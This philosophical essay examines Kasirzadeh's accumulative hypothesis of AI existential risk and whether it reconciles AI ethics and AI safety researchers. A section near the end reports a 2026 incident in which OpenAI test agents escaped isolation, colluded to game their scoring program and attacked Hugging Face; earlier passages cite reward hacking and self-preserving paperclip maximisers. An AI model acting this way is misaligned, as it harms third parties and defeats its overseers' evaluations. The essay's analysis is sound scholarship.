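# The accumulative hypothesis as a bridge between AI ethics and AI safety

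## AI ethics, AI safety and the accumulative hypothesis

According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from artificial intelligence, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, could weaken societies over the years until a shock they can no longer absorb causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Such a catastrophe is usually imagined as the work of a superintelligent machine, but the hypothesis holds that it can also happen in this gradual way. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the hypothesis and defended it in full in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, posted as a preprint in January 2024 and published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. She hoped, among other things, to reconcile researchers in AI ethics and AI safety, who often disagree about which dangers of AI deserve the effort.

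### Two research communities

Researchers in AI ethics study the harms that deployed AI systems cause, such as discrimination, opacity and surveillance, and ask who bears them. Researchers in AI safety study how capable AI systems fail or escape human control, including in ways that threaten humanity as a whole. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI, admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names were synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström (2024), a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, repeats the comparison in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He thinks that Aaronson exaggerated, but that the hostility is real and regrettable.

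The novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility of machines taking control in 1863, and Alan Turing raised it again in 1950. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety as a field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would become of people once they had built something far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016 a group of machine-learning researchers turned this worry into an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess might disable its camera. This is a nuisance in a cleaning robot, but safety researchers care about it because a far more powerful system might exploit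 the same kind of loophole, and people might then be unable to correct it.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good, has heavily shaped AI safety, and many effective altruists rank preventing human extinction among the most important causes. Critics have complained that this connection made the field ideologically uniform and hard for outsiders to enter. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports this complaint and adds that safety researchers have since widened their work to include governance and the safety of whole systems, including people.

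AI ethics grew out of different fields: critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. According to Bo and colleagues, it gathered momentum once AI systems in everyday use began to cause visible, documented harm. Bias is the typical problem. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found that they made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. An engineer might treat this only as a fault in the training data, but a researcher in AI ethics is likely to also ask who chose the data, who bought the program, and who answers for its mistakes.

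The two communities can therefore diagnose the same failure differently. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers often find a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers find a social arrangement that has passed old inequities on to a machine. The communities also approach "alignment" differently. In AI safety it mostly means getting a system to pursue the goal that people intended, while the pressing question for AI ethics researchers is whose goal that was.

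AI ethics and AI safety researchers also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two main conferences, both dating from 2018: the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), and its newest findings often appear as preprints and blog posts. Safety researchers also publish at large general machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML. The two communities do meet through the recently founded International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Bo and colleagues recruited participants for a survey of both communities mainly through its 2026 conference, because many technical safety researchers attend it. Several counts of papers and co-authors confirm that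 such mixing is still unusual.

People sometimes describe the split between AI ethics and AI safety as one between near-term and long-term problems. Häggström thinks, with good reason, that this language is no longer useful. In 2020 the most careful forecast put AI that could transform civilisation about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, which is hardly long-term. The better contrast is between present harms, which AI systems already cause, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

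Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons why the communities drifted apart. First, early writers on existential risk pictured AI as a single agent pursuing rewards in an environment, a model that mostly left out institutions such as courts, employers and newspapers, while writers on ethical risks used a much broader framework. Second, several of the best-known writers on existential risk hold worldviews, such as effective altruism, that many people in AI ethics find objectionable or irrelevant.

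### What makes a risk existential

Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as either the extinction of humanity or a permanent loss of its potential. Existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, but Kasirzadeh considers only humanity because most of the debate does. Her argument depends on the second part of Ord's definition, which includes a world where some people survive but can never rebuild what they lost.

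Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 showed how far apart the two kinds of concern can seem. Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's neural networks, wanted to warn the public that machines might soon surpass people and take control. A CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru, whose time at Google had ended in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper she had co-written. That paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned about bias in language models, the models' environmental and financial costs, and how easily fluent text can mislead.

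Kasirzadeh reports Hinton as saying that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which are not "existentially serious". Mohammad Hosseini's opinion piece for West Hawaii Today (2023) gives a slightly fuller version of his answer. "They were rather different concerns from mine," Hinton said, and they "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over. So he was ranking the two concerns, as he did more carefully in a remark that Häggström quotes, where he called bias and discrimination the lesser threat to humanity, but one that people must confront urgently.

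The remark angered many in AI ethics. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, called it "stunning" in a Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said the harms that AI does now fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in precarious jobs, and are already existential for them. Whittaker used "existential" to mean a threat to the existence of particular people, whereas Hinton meant a threat to the species. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also concerns the species. She claims that harms of the kind Gebru described can lead, through many steps, to the outcome Hinton fears.

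Kasirzadeh sees the exchange as one example of a general habit among writers on AI risk. They usually sort dangers by scope and severity, separating existential risks from social or ethical ones, and seldom ask whether one kind can lead to the other.

### The two hypotheses

She calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis and states it for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. On this view, existential risk from such AI concerns "the possibility of abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She notes that the view does not depend on general intelligence and would apply equally well to a narrower system with extremely dangerous abilities.

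Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is the standard illustration of existential risk from AI. A superintelligent machine is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and that human bodies contain atoms it could use, so it wipes out humanity in order to make more paperclips. The story rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a brilliant machine can have a foolish or terrible goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to preserve itself and remove obstacles.

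Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the accumulative hypothesis, in which AI existential risks "accumulate through a series of lower-severity disruptions over extensive duration". Together the disruptions erode systemic resilience, the ability of connected social systems to absorb a shock and recover from it, "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse". The disruptions come from what she calls the social risks of AI, of which she lists six kinds: unaccountable and opaque systems, unfairness and bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and damage to political, economic or environmental stability.

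Not everyone who works on existential risk holds the decisive hypothesis, as she says, and several researchers had already begun to look at slower routes. But Ord's wording strongly supports the conventional view. He uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", and he excludes a set of events that do great harm only when added together. Taken strictly, that would rule out the accumulative hypothesis by definition. It is not clear how much this matters, because her hypothesis also ends in a sudden collapse, which a reader of Ord could call the decisive event. The real disagreement is whether the collapse needs an extremely capable AI to cause it, or whether a long series of lesser disruptions could leave a society unable to survive a shock that it would once have withstood.

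Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total, and to the slow build-up of nuclear arsenals. The nuclear comparison is weaker because larger arsenals make a sudden disaster more likely or more deadly, but need not wear down anybody's ability to cope with shocks in the meantime. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who has taken up the distinction, uses nuclear war as her model of a decisive risk, since a few people with central control over the weapons could start one on purpose.

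Vredenburgh's example of the accumulative kind, which she calls "aggregative", is the financial crisis, and it fits much better. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For most of that time the banking system still coped with shocks, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. These shortfalls did no wider damage, so they gave regulators no reason to tighten the rules. Once reserves fell past a certain point, a single trigger could act on the weaknesses of many banks at once. If AI weakened societies in this way, there might be very few visible signs until late in the process. Vredenburgh concludes that somebody would have to deliberately test the resilience of the whole system, as central banks now do with stress tests.

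### From a small fault to a collapse

To explain how minor disruptions could add up, Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A system has components, connections through which they influence each other, and a boundary separating it from its surroundings. She describes four stages by which a disruption in one component can transform the whole system.

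The process begins with a perturbation, which may be very small, such as a software bug in a single AI model or corrupted data that several models share. The disturbance then spreads through the network's connections. For example, a trading error triggers automatic responses from other trading programs, or the failure of one power station strains the rest of the grid.

The effects then compound, growing as they spread. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways this can happen with AI. In an error cascade, one system produces a faulty output, other systems build on it, and the fault grows at each step. In a feedback loop, the effects of a disturbance return to where it started and strengthen it. In her political example, a government increases surveillance of its citizens, they resist, the government responds with even more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each cycle.

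In the last stage, the system crosses a threshold. It can recover from pressure up to a critical point, but beyond that a slight further push abruptly changes its state. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under rising pressure. An observer can therefore learn rather little about why the glass broke from the size of the final push.

Kasirzadeh applies the four stages to three large subsystems of the modern world (economic, political and military) and argues that changes in each compound through the others. The stages give her a way to describe a collapse, but not a working model of one. Her graph illustrating the two hypotheses has no units on its time axis, and she leaves the question of where the critical thresholds lie to other work. She calls for computer simulations to develop and test the idea. Until someone builds them, the four stages show that a slow route to catastrophe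 is coherent, but not how likely it is. She claims only that she sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

She uses the same vocabulary to contrast the two pathways in three respects. One is the source of the disturbance, which on the decisive pathway is a single superintelligence. On the accumulative pathway, it is many separate AI systems that each cause trouble locally.

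Disruptions from a superintelligence and from ordinary AI systems would also spread differently. A superintelligence with access to factories, energy grids and communications could quickly reach every important subsystem. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of institutions and people, so their disruptions spread more selectively and do the most damage where they meet.

The pathways differ, finally, in how the catastrophe develops. The paperclip maximiser acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing limits this growth the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. The accumulative pathway does have limits at first, because societies repair some of the damage, and Kasirzadeh draws the path as a zigzag to show these partial recoveries. Over time, the capacity for repair declines until each new disruption is more likely to reinforce earlier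 ones than to prompt a correction.

### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is MISTER, a thought experiment set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, AI assistants and networked devices, including mirrors and refrigerators, have become part of almost everything people do, and all five problems have been growing for years.

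Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is close to impossible, and each successful manipulation makes its victims easier to manipulate again. Criminals hack household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and autocracies constantly watch their citizens, people censor themselves, and AI systems subject some citizens to discriminatory scrutiny.

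Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments have tried a universal basic income, but corporations resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The world has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc, each with its own technology and finance. Automated trading makes markets more volatile.

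The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack that strikes critical power grids on three continents at the same time, leaving billions of people without electricity. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised, and the economic collapse leads to protests and riots. Because years of disinformation have eroded people's trust in their governments and one another, old divisions harden and efforts to restore order fail. Faults in AI systems that had seemed minor grow worse in the turmoil and spread to healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to respond jointly. Regional conflicts widen into larger wars, in which desperate or opportunistic states and armed groups may use AI weapons without legal restraint.

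Each step is easy enough to imagine, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for any of them. The problems in her acronym contribute unequally to the collapse. Disinformation has a clear role, because it prevents people from cooperating when they most need to. Surveillance and discriminatory profiling make up much of the background, but after the power fails they contribute only through the loss of trust and the violated rights that she lists among the converging causes. The designed pathogens never reappear. The collapse begins with a huge cyberattack, which many AI safety researchers would have counted among their own concerns.

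The last step is the hardest to establish, because wars during a worldwide blackout would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovered. Kasirzadeh writes here of "the potential for irreversible collapse". She considers the objection that civilisations have fallen before without ending humanity, and replies that the world is now far more tightly connected than before, so a failure in one region quickly becomes a failure everywhere, as with COVID-19. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast a disruption can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since the world's economies and supply chains did not collapse beyond repair.

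Kasirzadeh writes in a footnote that "not all social or ethical risks have existential implications," and she chose for her scenario those that could significantly affect whole systems. She offers no test for identifying these risks, so the hypothesis alone is not enough to determine whether a biased hiring program is one of them.

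## The argument that the hypothesis reconciles the two communities

Kasirzadeh announces in her abstract that the accumulative view "can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risks". She never sets the argument out in numbered steps, but the closing sections of her paper contain enough to reconstruct it:

1. Some present harms weaken systemic resilience.
2. The weaker systemic resilience is, the more likely a shock is to cause a collapse from which humanity cannot recover.
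3. So these present harms contribute to existential risk.
4. AI ethics and AI safety researchers conflict because they treat social risks and existential risks as separate.
5. So if both communities accepted that some present harms contribute to existential risk, the conflict would end.

Nearly all of her paper is about how societies fail (steps 1 to 3), and very little is about why researchers quarrel (steps 4 and 5). Whether bias, disinformation and surveillance weaken systemic resilience is an empirical question with its own evidence. Even if they do, the conclusion follows only if separating the two kinds of risk causes all or most of the conflict.

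Her wording is more careful in places. She calls a sharp division between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound", a criticism of how people reason about risk, and hopes for "a more unified and constructive dialogue". Two researchers could accept the criticism, talk more constructively, and still compete for the same grant. But she does use the word "reconcile", so it is fair to ask how much of the conflict her argument could remove.

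### One framework for fragmented risks

Kasirzadeh's practical complaint is what she calls "the risk fragmentation problem". Researchers, companies and governments sort the dangers of AI under headings such as social and ethical, catastrophic, extreme, and existential risks. Each heading has its own methods of assessment, and people who use one set rarely consult the others. She thinks that even together the headings don't cover everything, which leaves "dangerous blind spots where risks can accumulate unnoticed".

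She gives no worked example, but suppose that a company's safety team checks whether its new model could help somebody make a weapon, and a regulator checks whether a bank using the model discriminates against some applicants. Both might do their jobs well without noticing that forty other banks have adopted the same model, so a single fault in it could distort lending across the country.

She proposes governing the two kinds of existential risk differently but within one framework. Decisive risks would come under central control, modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Inspectors would monitor the development of advanced AI internationally, developers would follow strict protocols, and governments would prepare a joint emergency response. She wants distributed monitoring for accumulative risks. Many oversight bodies would each watch one sector and share what they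 found, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. They would issue a warning when the combined disruptions approached a critical threshold. She thinks existing regulators could do much of this work. Because some of these risks are very hard to quantify, she also doubts that cost-benefit analysis is enough and suggests combining it with precaution.

Nobody knows where the thresholds are. Kasirzadeh suggests using historical precedent and expert consensus to set them, and she counts early warning signs among the open questions. She answers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything by saying that the complexity is "actually a key advantage" because it encourages people to build better monitoring. This is a good reason to want monitoring, but it doesn't show that monitoring would work, since the banks in Vredenburgh's example had regulators throughout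 and the crisis still happened.

However, the governance proposal does not depend on the most contested part of the hypothesis, the claim that accumulated harms could be existential. Kasirzadeh remarks that a weaker version about accumulative catastrophes, existential or not, could also connect the separate frameworks. In the banking example, the regulator would want to know about the other forty banks even if she was confident that humanity would survive a lending crisis.

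### What she asks of each community

Kasirzadeh asks safety researchers to keep investigating how a superintelligence might fail, but to give "equal attention" to how social risks compound into existential ones. She expects some methods to apply to both kinds of risk. For example, researchers first built interpretable models, whose decisions people can follow, to deal with social risks. Safety researchers now pursue mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network is computing internally, partly to detect dangerous behaviour.

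Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes the request more concrete. She wants mandatory robustness tests for AI systems wherever safety or people's rights are at stake, and a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation. She also wants funding for open-source oversight tools that smaller developers and regulators could use, and for interdisciplinary bodies to audit models and replicate researchers' claims. A safety researcher who had spent years on superintelligence would have to change her work considerably to contribute to most of this.

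Ethics researchers would have to change less than safety researchers. Kasirzadeh does not ask them to study superintelligence, or even to believe it is possible, since the accumulative hypothesis could be true without it. They could continue their current work and argue that it deserves some of the urgency people attach to human extinction.

But they would face other drawbacks. Her framework includes central control of advanced AI, so anyone who endorsed all of it would be supporting nuclear-style inspections to prevent an event that many ethics researchers regard as fantasy. They would also have to describe their subject in someone else's vocabulary. In November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, said that AI policy must address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Many people applauded her for including present harms. Chen (2023), the policy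 director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, was warier, observing in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) goes further than Harris and defines AI safety as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy is already safety research, and people should judge each project on its merits. This would unite the two fields without requiring anyone to defend a long causal chain. But it would not settle who decides which safety work gets done. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from current systems. An ethics researcher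 who saw this could reasonably hesitate to call her own work safety.

Safety researchers would have to change their research much more than ethics researchers would, but ethics researchers would have to accept a way of talking about their work that many of them distrust.

### What else divides them

According to step 4, the communities conflict because they treat the two kinds of risk as separate. Kasirzadeh suggests a different order of causes in her thirteenth footnote, where she gives two reasons why the communities drifted apart. She writes that the clash over worldviews such as effective altruism "has led to a significant schism between these domains of risk". If she is right, the separation of the risks is largely a result of the disagreement between the communities, and convincing everybody that the risks are connected would not remove the source of that disagreement. She reasonably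 says that a proper study of the matter is beyond the scope of her paper, but her argument for reconciliation depends on what such a study would find.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the picture of two hostile camps is mostly a caricature. Both communities worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, for example, and support many of the same policies. But the paper also finds real differences, and its authors suspect that one of the most basic is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally expect that continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable agents possible, while ethics researchers mostly consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Whittaker, quoted by Häggström, has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The accumulative hypothesis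 cannot settle this disagreement, because it adds a second route to catastrophe without changing the probability of an AI takeover. People who put that probability at ten per cent will still disagree with people who put it at zero about whether to spend a great deal of money on preventing a takeover.

Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Safety research mainly reflects the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations. AI ethics leans towards egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give special weight to people who are already badly off. Kasirzadeh's argument gives utilitarians a new reason to care about a biased welfare system, but egalitarians already had a sufficient reason and may object to the implication that they needed another.

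The communities also disagree about evidence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that scholars differ in how probable they think a danger must be before it justifies far-reaching action, and in what they accept as evidence of it. When a present-day system fails in a laboratory, some researchers see a small-scale demonstration of how a powerful system could go wrong, while others consider that extrapolation unwarranted. The same dispute applies to Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario, which is also a thought experiment. Its components are more familiar than Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but nobody has observed AI-driven harms accumulating into a global collapse. A reader who dismisses Bostrom's scenario as speculation could therefore dismiss hers on fairly similar grounds.

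The two communities also view power differently. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics tend to hold developers responsible for what they build, while people in AI safety more often see developers as caught in races and economic pressures that no individual controls. Many ethics researchers add that talk of extinction benefits the companies, since it makes their products sound powerful and encourages investors. Some would welcome cooperation if safety researchers admitted that it does, whether or not the danger is real. The accumulative hypothesis may help here because, although it also concerns existential risk, it locates much of the danger in products that companies already sell, which makes it less useful for marketing.

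The belief that concern about extinction takes resources from present harms is also enough to cause resentment, though whether it does so is a disputed empirical question. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide between the communities as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding. They suspect that private funding, lobbying and sociological differences may be the main causes of the most hostile exchanges. Their suspicion is hard to reconcile with step 4, and it is shared by Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis.

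The gap in worldview can be wider still. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Gebru, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. She argues that it was a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal, and that it now covers unrelated systems for folding proteins, playing chess, matching faces and producing text. The accumulative hypothesis is easier to combine with this view than the decisive one is, since it concerns many separate systems. But a reader convinced by Bender would want to know why anyone should add up the harms from a face-matching program and a chatbot, instead of the harms from the companies and governments that use them.

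### Whether there was ever a schism

In her July 2023 essay *Talking about a "schism" is ahistorical*, Bender objects to the word "schism", which implies that a single community split. AI safety and AI ethics have separate origins, which supports her objection, and Bristow and colleagues add that the two communities have in many cases hardly interacted. Kasirzadeh's "schism" is therefore the wrong word, and "reconcile" is slightly misleading too, because it suggests a past partnership to restore.

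Bender objects to much more than the choice of words, though. As Bristow and colleagues report the essay, she finds nothing of value in the concerns about existential risk, and she says elites find them gripping because such people are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". The following month, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Bender, 2023) called for regulation based on research into real harms, not on "glorified press releases about existential risks". Someone who thinks this has no reason to welcome Kasirzadeh's treatment of present harms as existential risks, and Bender would probably see it as more of the same hype.

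Bristow and colleagues believe that few people reject the other side so completely. For everyone else, they borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. Almost everybody accepts the concept of justice, but people disagree about which detailed conception of it is correct. Similarly, a critic could accept the concept of AI safety and reject a particular conception of it, such as one in which building a machine with general intelligence is humanity's destiny. This seems a sensible way to treat Bender's objection, because people can begin to cooperate even if, as she rightly says, there was no united field to split.

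### When safety became a present concern

Bender's contrast between real harms and hype no longer closely matches the divide between the two communities. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company. OpenAI later invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate.

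In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored their tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. About 700 later took part in the attack. Early accounts said the agents were stealing answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

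Safety researchers have written about this kind of behaviour for years. One example from 2016 was a hypothetical cleaning robot that disables its camera. Ten years later, agents attacked a real company to get a passing score. So it is no longer true that safety researchers study a possible future while ethics researchers study the present. The incident also fits neither of Kasirzadeh's hypotheses neatly. It was a limited disruption of the sort she expects to accumulate, but it happened because a group of highly capable agents escaped control, which the decisive hypothesis would lead people to worry about.

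The response to the incident has created some common ground. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. This proposal closely resembles the database of near misses that Kasirzadeh proposed a year earlier.

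The investigation also raised questions that AI ethics researchers have long asked about who gets to investigate a powerful company, and on what terms. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They admit that while drafting and editing they thought about the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. It would be useful for people from both communities to work on these questions, and they could do so without having any view on whether present harms might one day add up to an existential catastrophe.

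### Three kinds of bridge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour this kind of cooperation. They distinguish at least three senses of "bridging": bridging communities, by creating shared institutions and working relationships; bridging worldviews, by addressing the moral and political values behind each side's priorities; and bridging problems, by finding research questions that both sides need to answer. They argue only for bridging problems. They think uniting the communities or their worldviews may be impossible, because their priorities and funding differ so much, and perhaps undesirable, because independent groups can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. They do expect work on shared problems to bring some people from the two communities together eventually.

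They also distinguish four modes of engagement between the two sides. One is radical confrontation, which means trying to discredit the other side. Their example is papers arguing that fears of losing control over AI presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. "Radical" seems a harsh name for an argument that could well be correct. They accept that confrontation can be productive, for instance by showing whose evidence people treat as authoritative.

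Disengagement means refusing to discuss the substance of the disagreement, as when a speaker answers a hard question about values by asking everyone to focus on the technical work. Most papers in both fields are disengaged in this sense. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides share a conference or a project but keep their agendas separate. One team might work on fairness and another on alignment, without anyone asking how their work interacts.

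Critical bridging means stating the disagreements openly while working together on a problem that matters to both sides. For example, some researchers use reward modelling, a safety technique for training systems on people's preferences, to investigate whose values a system should follow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give another example of why dividing the work between the two communities may not be enough. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. If one team works only on toxicity and another only on discrimination, the first may make the second's problem worse without either team finding out why.

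The accumulative hypothesis could supply this kind of bridge between problems. To find out which harms weaken systemic resilience and how they interact, researchers would need detailed knowledge of how AI systems harm people and some practice in thinking about how complex systems fail. Neither community has enough of both. But the toxic speech problem is a more promising place to start, because researchers can run the experiments this year, whereas Kasirzadeh's question requires models of whole societies that nobody has built yet.

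The hypothesis would do much less for the other two kinds of bridge. It creates no joint institutions and redirects no funding. It also doesn't bridge worldviews, because its appeal depends on already thinking that preventing existential catastrophe is especially important. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh seem to agree, since they cite Kasirzadeh's earlier paper as "early work" towards a framework that would connect today's bias with a future loss of control, and leave building that framework as an open problem. They add that some disagreements between the communities reflect a legitimate variety of values, which a healthy field should preserve. This position is much more modest than the one in the earlier paper's abstract, and easier to defend.

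### Agreement without shared reasons

Others had tried to bring the two sides together before Kasirzadeh. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI, and pointed out continuities between them. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several questions. As Stix and Maas summarise their proposal, scholars should say separately how capable the AI systems they mean are, what impacts they expect, and how certain and how extreme those impacts are, with views on each question lying on a spectrum. These distinctions help to show what is unusual about the accumulative hypothesis, which doesn't obviously fit either label because it combines fairly ordinary capabilities with the most extreme outcome possible.

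Stix and Maas went further and asked what the two groups could do together while they still disagreed. They worried that policymakers would dismiss a divided community as a collection of interest groups. Their example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature and, they believed, deprived it of a chance to influence policy. They contrasted this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

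Stix and Maas propose a solution from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement. In such an agreement, people who cannot agree on principles support the same policy, each for their own reasons. This approach suits cases where the theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters had very different ideas of why people have rights.

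They suggest this could work in four areas of AI: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that shape people's behaviour. Somebody in AI ethics might support restrictions on opaque systems to protect citizens' autonomy and privacy from companies and governments. Somebody concerned with the far future might support the same restrictions for fear that a future regime could use such systems to make its own values permanent.

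Stix and Maas also came close to the accumulative hypothesis, remarking that present problems with AI are likely to affect how vulnerable society is to advanced AI later. But in their version, advanced AI still causes the catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's version, the catastrophe can happen without advanced AI. For her purposes this is an improvement, because it allows ethics researchers who don't believe in superintelligence to take the hypothesis seriously.

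Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have weaknesses. They can break down suddenly when circumstances change, since nobody has worked out how far they extend. An early agreement may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may settle for a vague principle, such as "companies should develop AI responsibly", which hides the disagreement without committing anyone to do anything.

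If the two communities can support the same policies for different reasons, they may not need Kasirzadeh's argument, and for many policies they probably don't. Kasirzadeh makes much the same point in her 2025 article, observing that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits.

Shared reasons become important when good policies compete for the same money. A regulator may be able to afford to investigate either police use of facial recognition or AI-generated election propaganda, but not both. A coalition that has only agreed to oppose both cannot tell her which to put first. If its members accepted the accumulative hypothesis, they could at least ask which does more to weaken systemic resilience. To answer, they would need separate evidence about each harm, because a society might tolerate one for decades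 but be badly weakened by the other.

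## Whether bias, disinformation and surveillance contribute to existential catastrophe

Someone who calls a present harm from AI "existential" may mean that it resembles an existential catastrophe, makes one more likely, or could cause one. Each claim needs its own evidence. Researchers have extensively documented how bias, disinformation and surveillance hurt people, but a harm can be serious and widespread without making humanity less likely to survive.

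### Resemblance, risk factor and cause

Whittaker was drawing a comparison when she said that AI's harms are already existential for some people. A family that loses its home because of a faulty benefits program may never recover, just as humanity would never recover from an existential catastrophe. The comparison can be apt, but it isn't evidence about how likely humanity is to collapse.

Ord calls something that makes a catastrophe more likely a risk factor. He explains the idea in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the podcast of a non-profit that gives career advice. Suppose somebody could press a button that ruled out war between great powers for the next century. How much would total existential risk fall? Ord guesses by about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six, so the threat of such a war contributes about one in sixty,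 even though humanity might well survive the war itself. More generally:

contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe without the factor)

This measure puts risk factors and direct threats on the same scale. For example, Ord puts the direct existential risk from climate change at about 0.1% over the century. He guesses that it contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, largely because it would strain governments and leave them less able to deal with other dangers. The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total.

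Kasirzadeh claims that present harms could together cause an existential catastrophe. In her account, their combined effects destroy civilisation, rather than just making a nuclear war or a pandemic harder to survive. No single harm has to be a cause for her claim to hold, as long as each is a risk factor and they reinforce one another.

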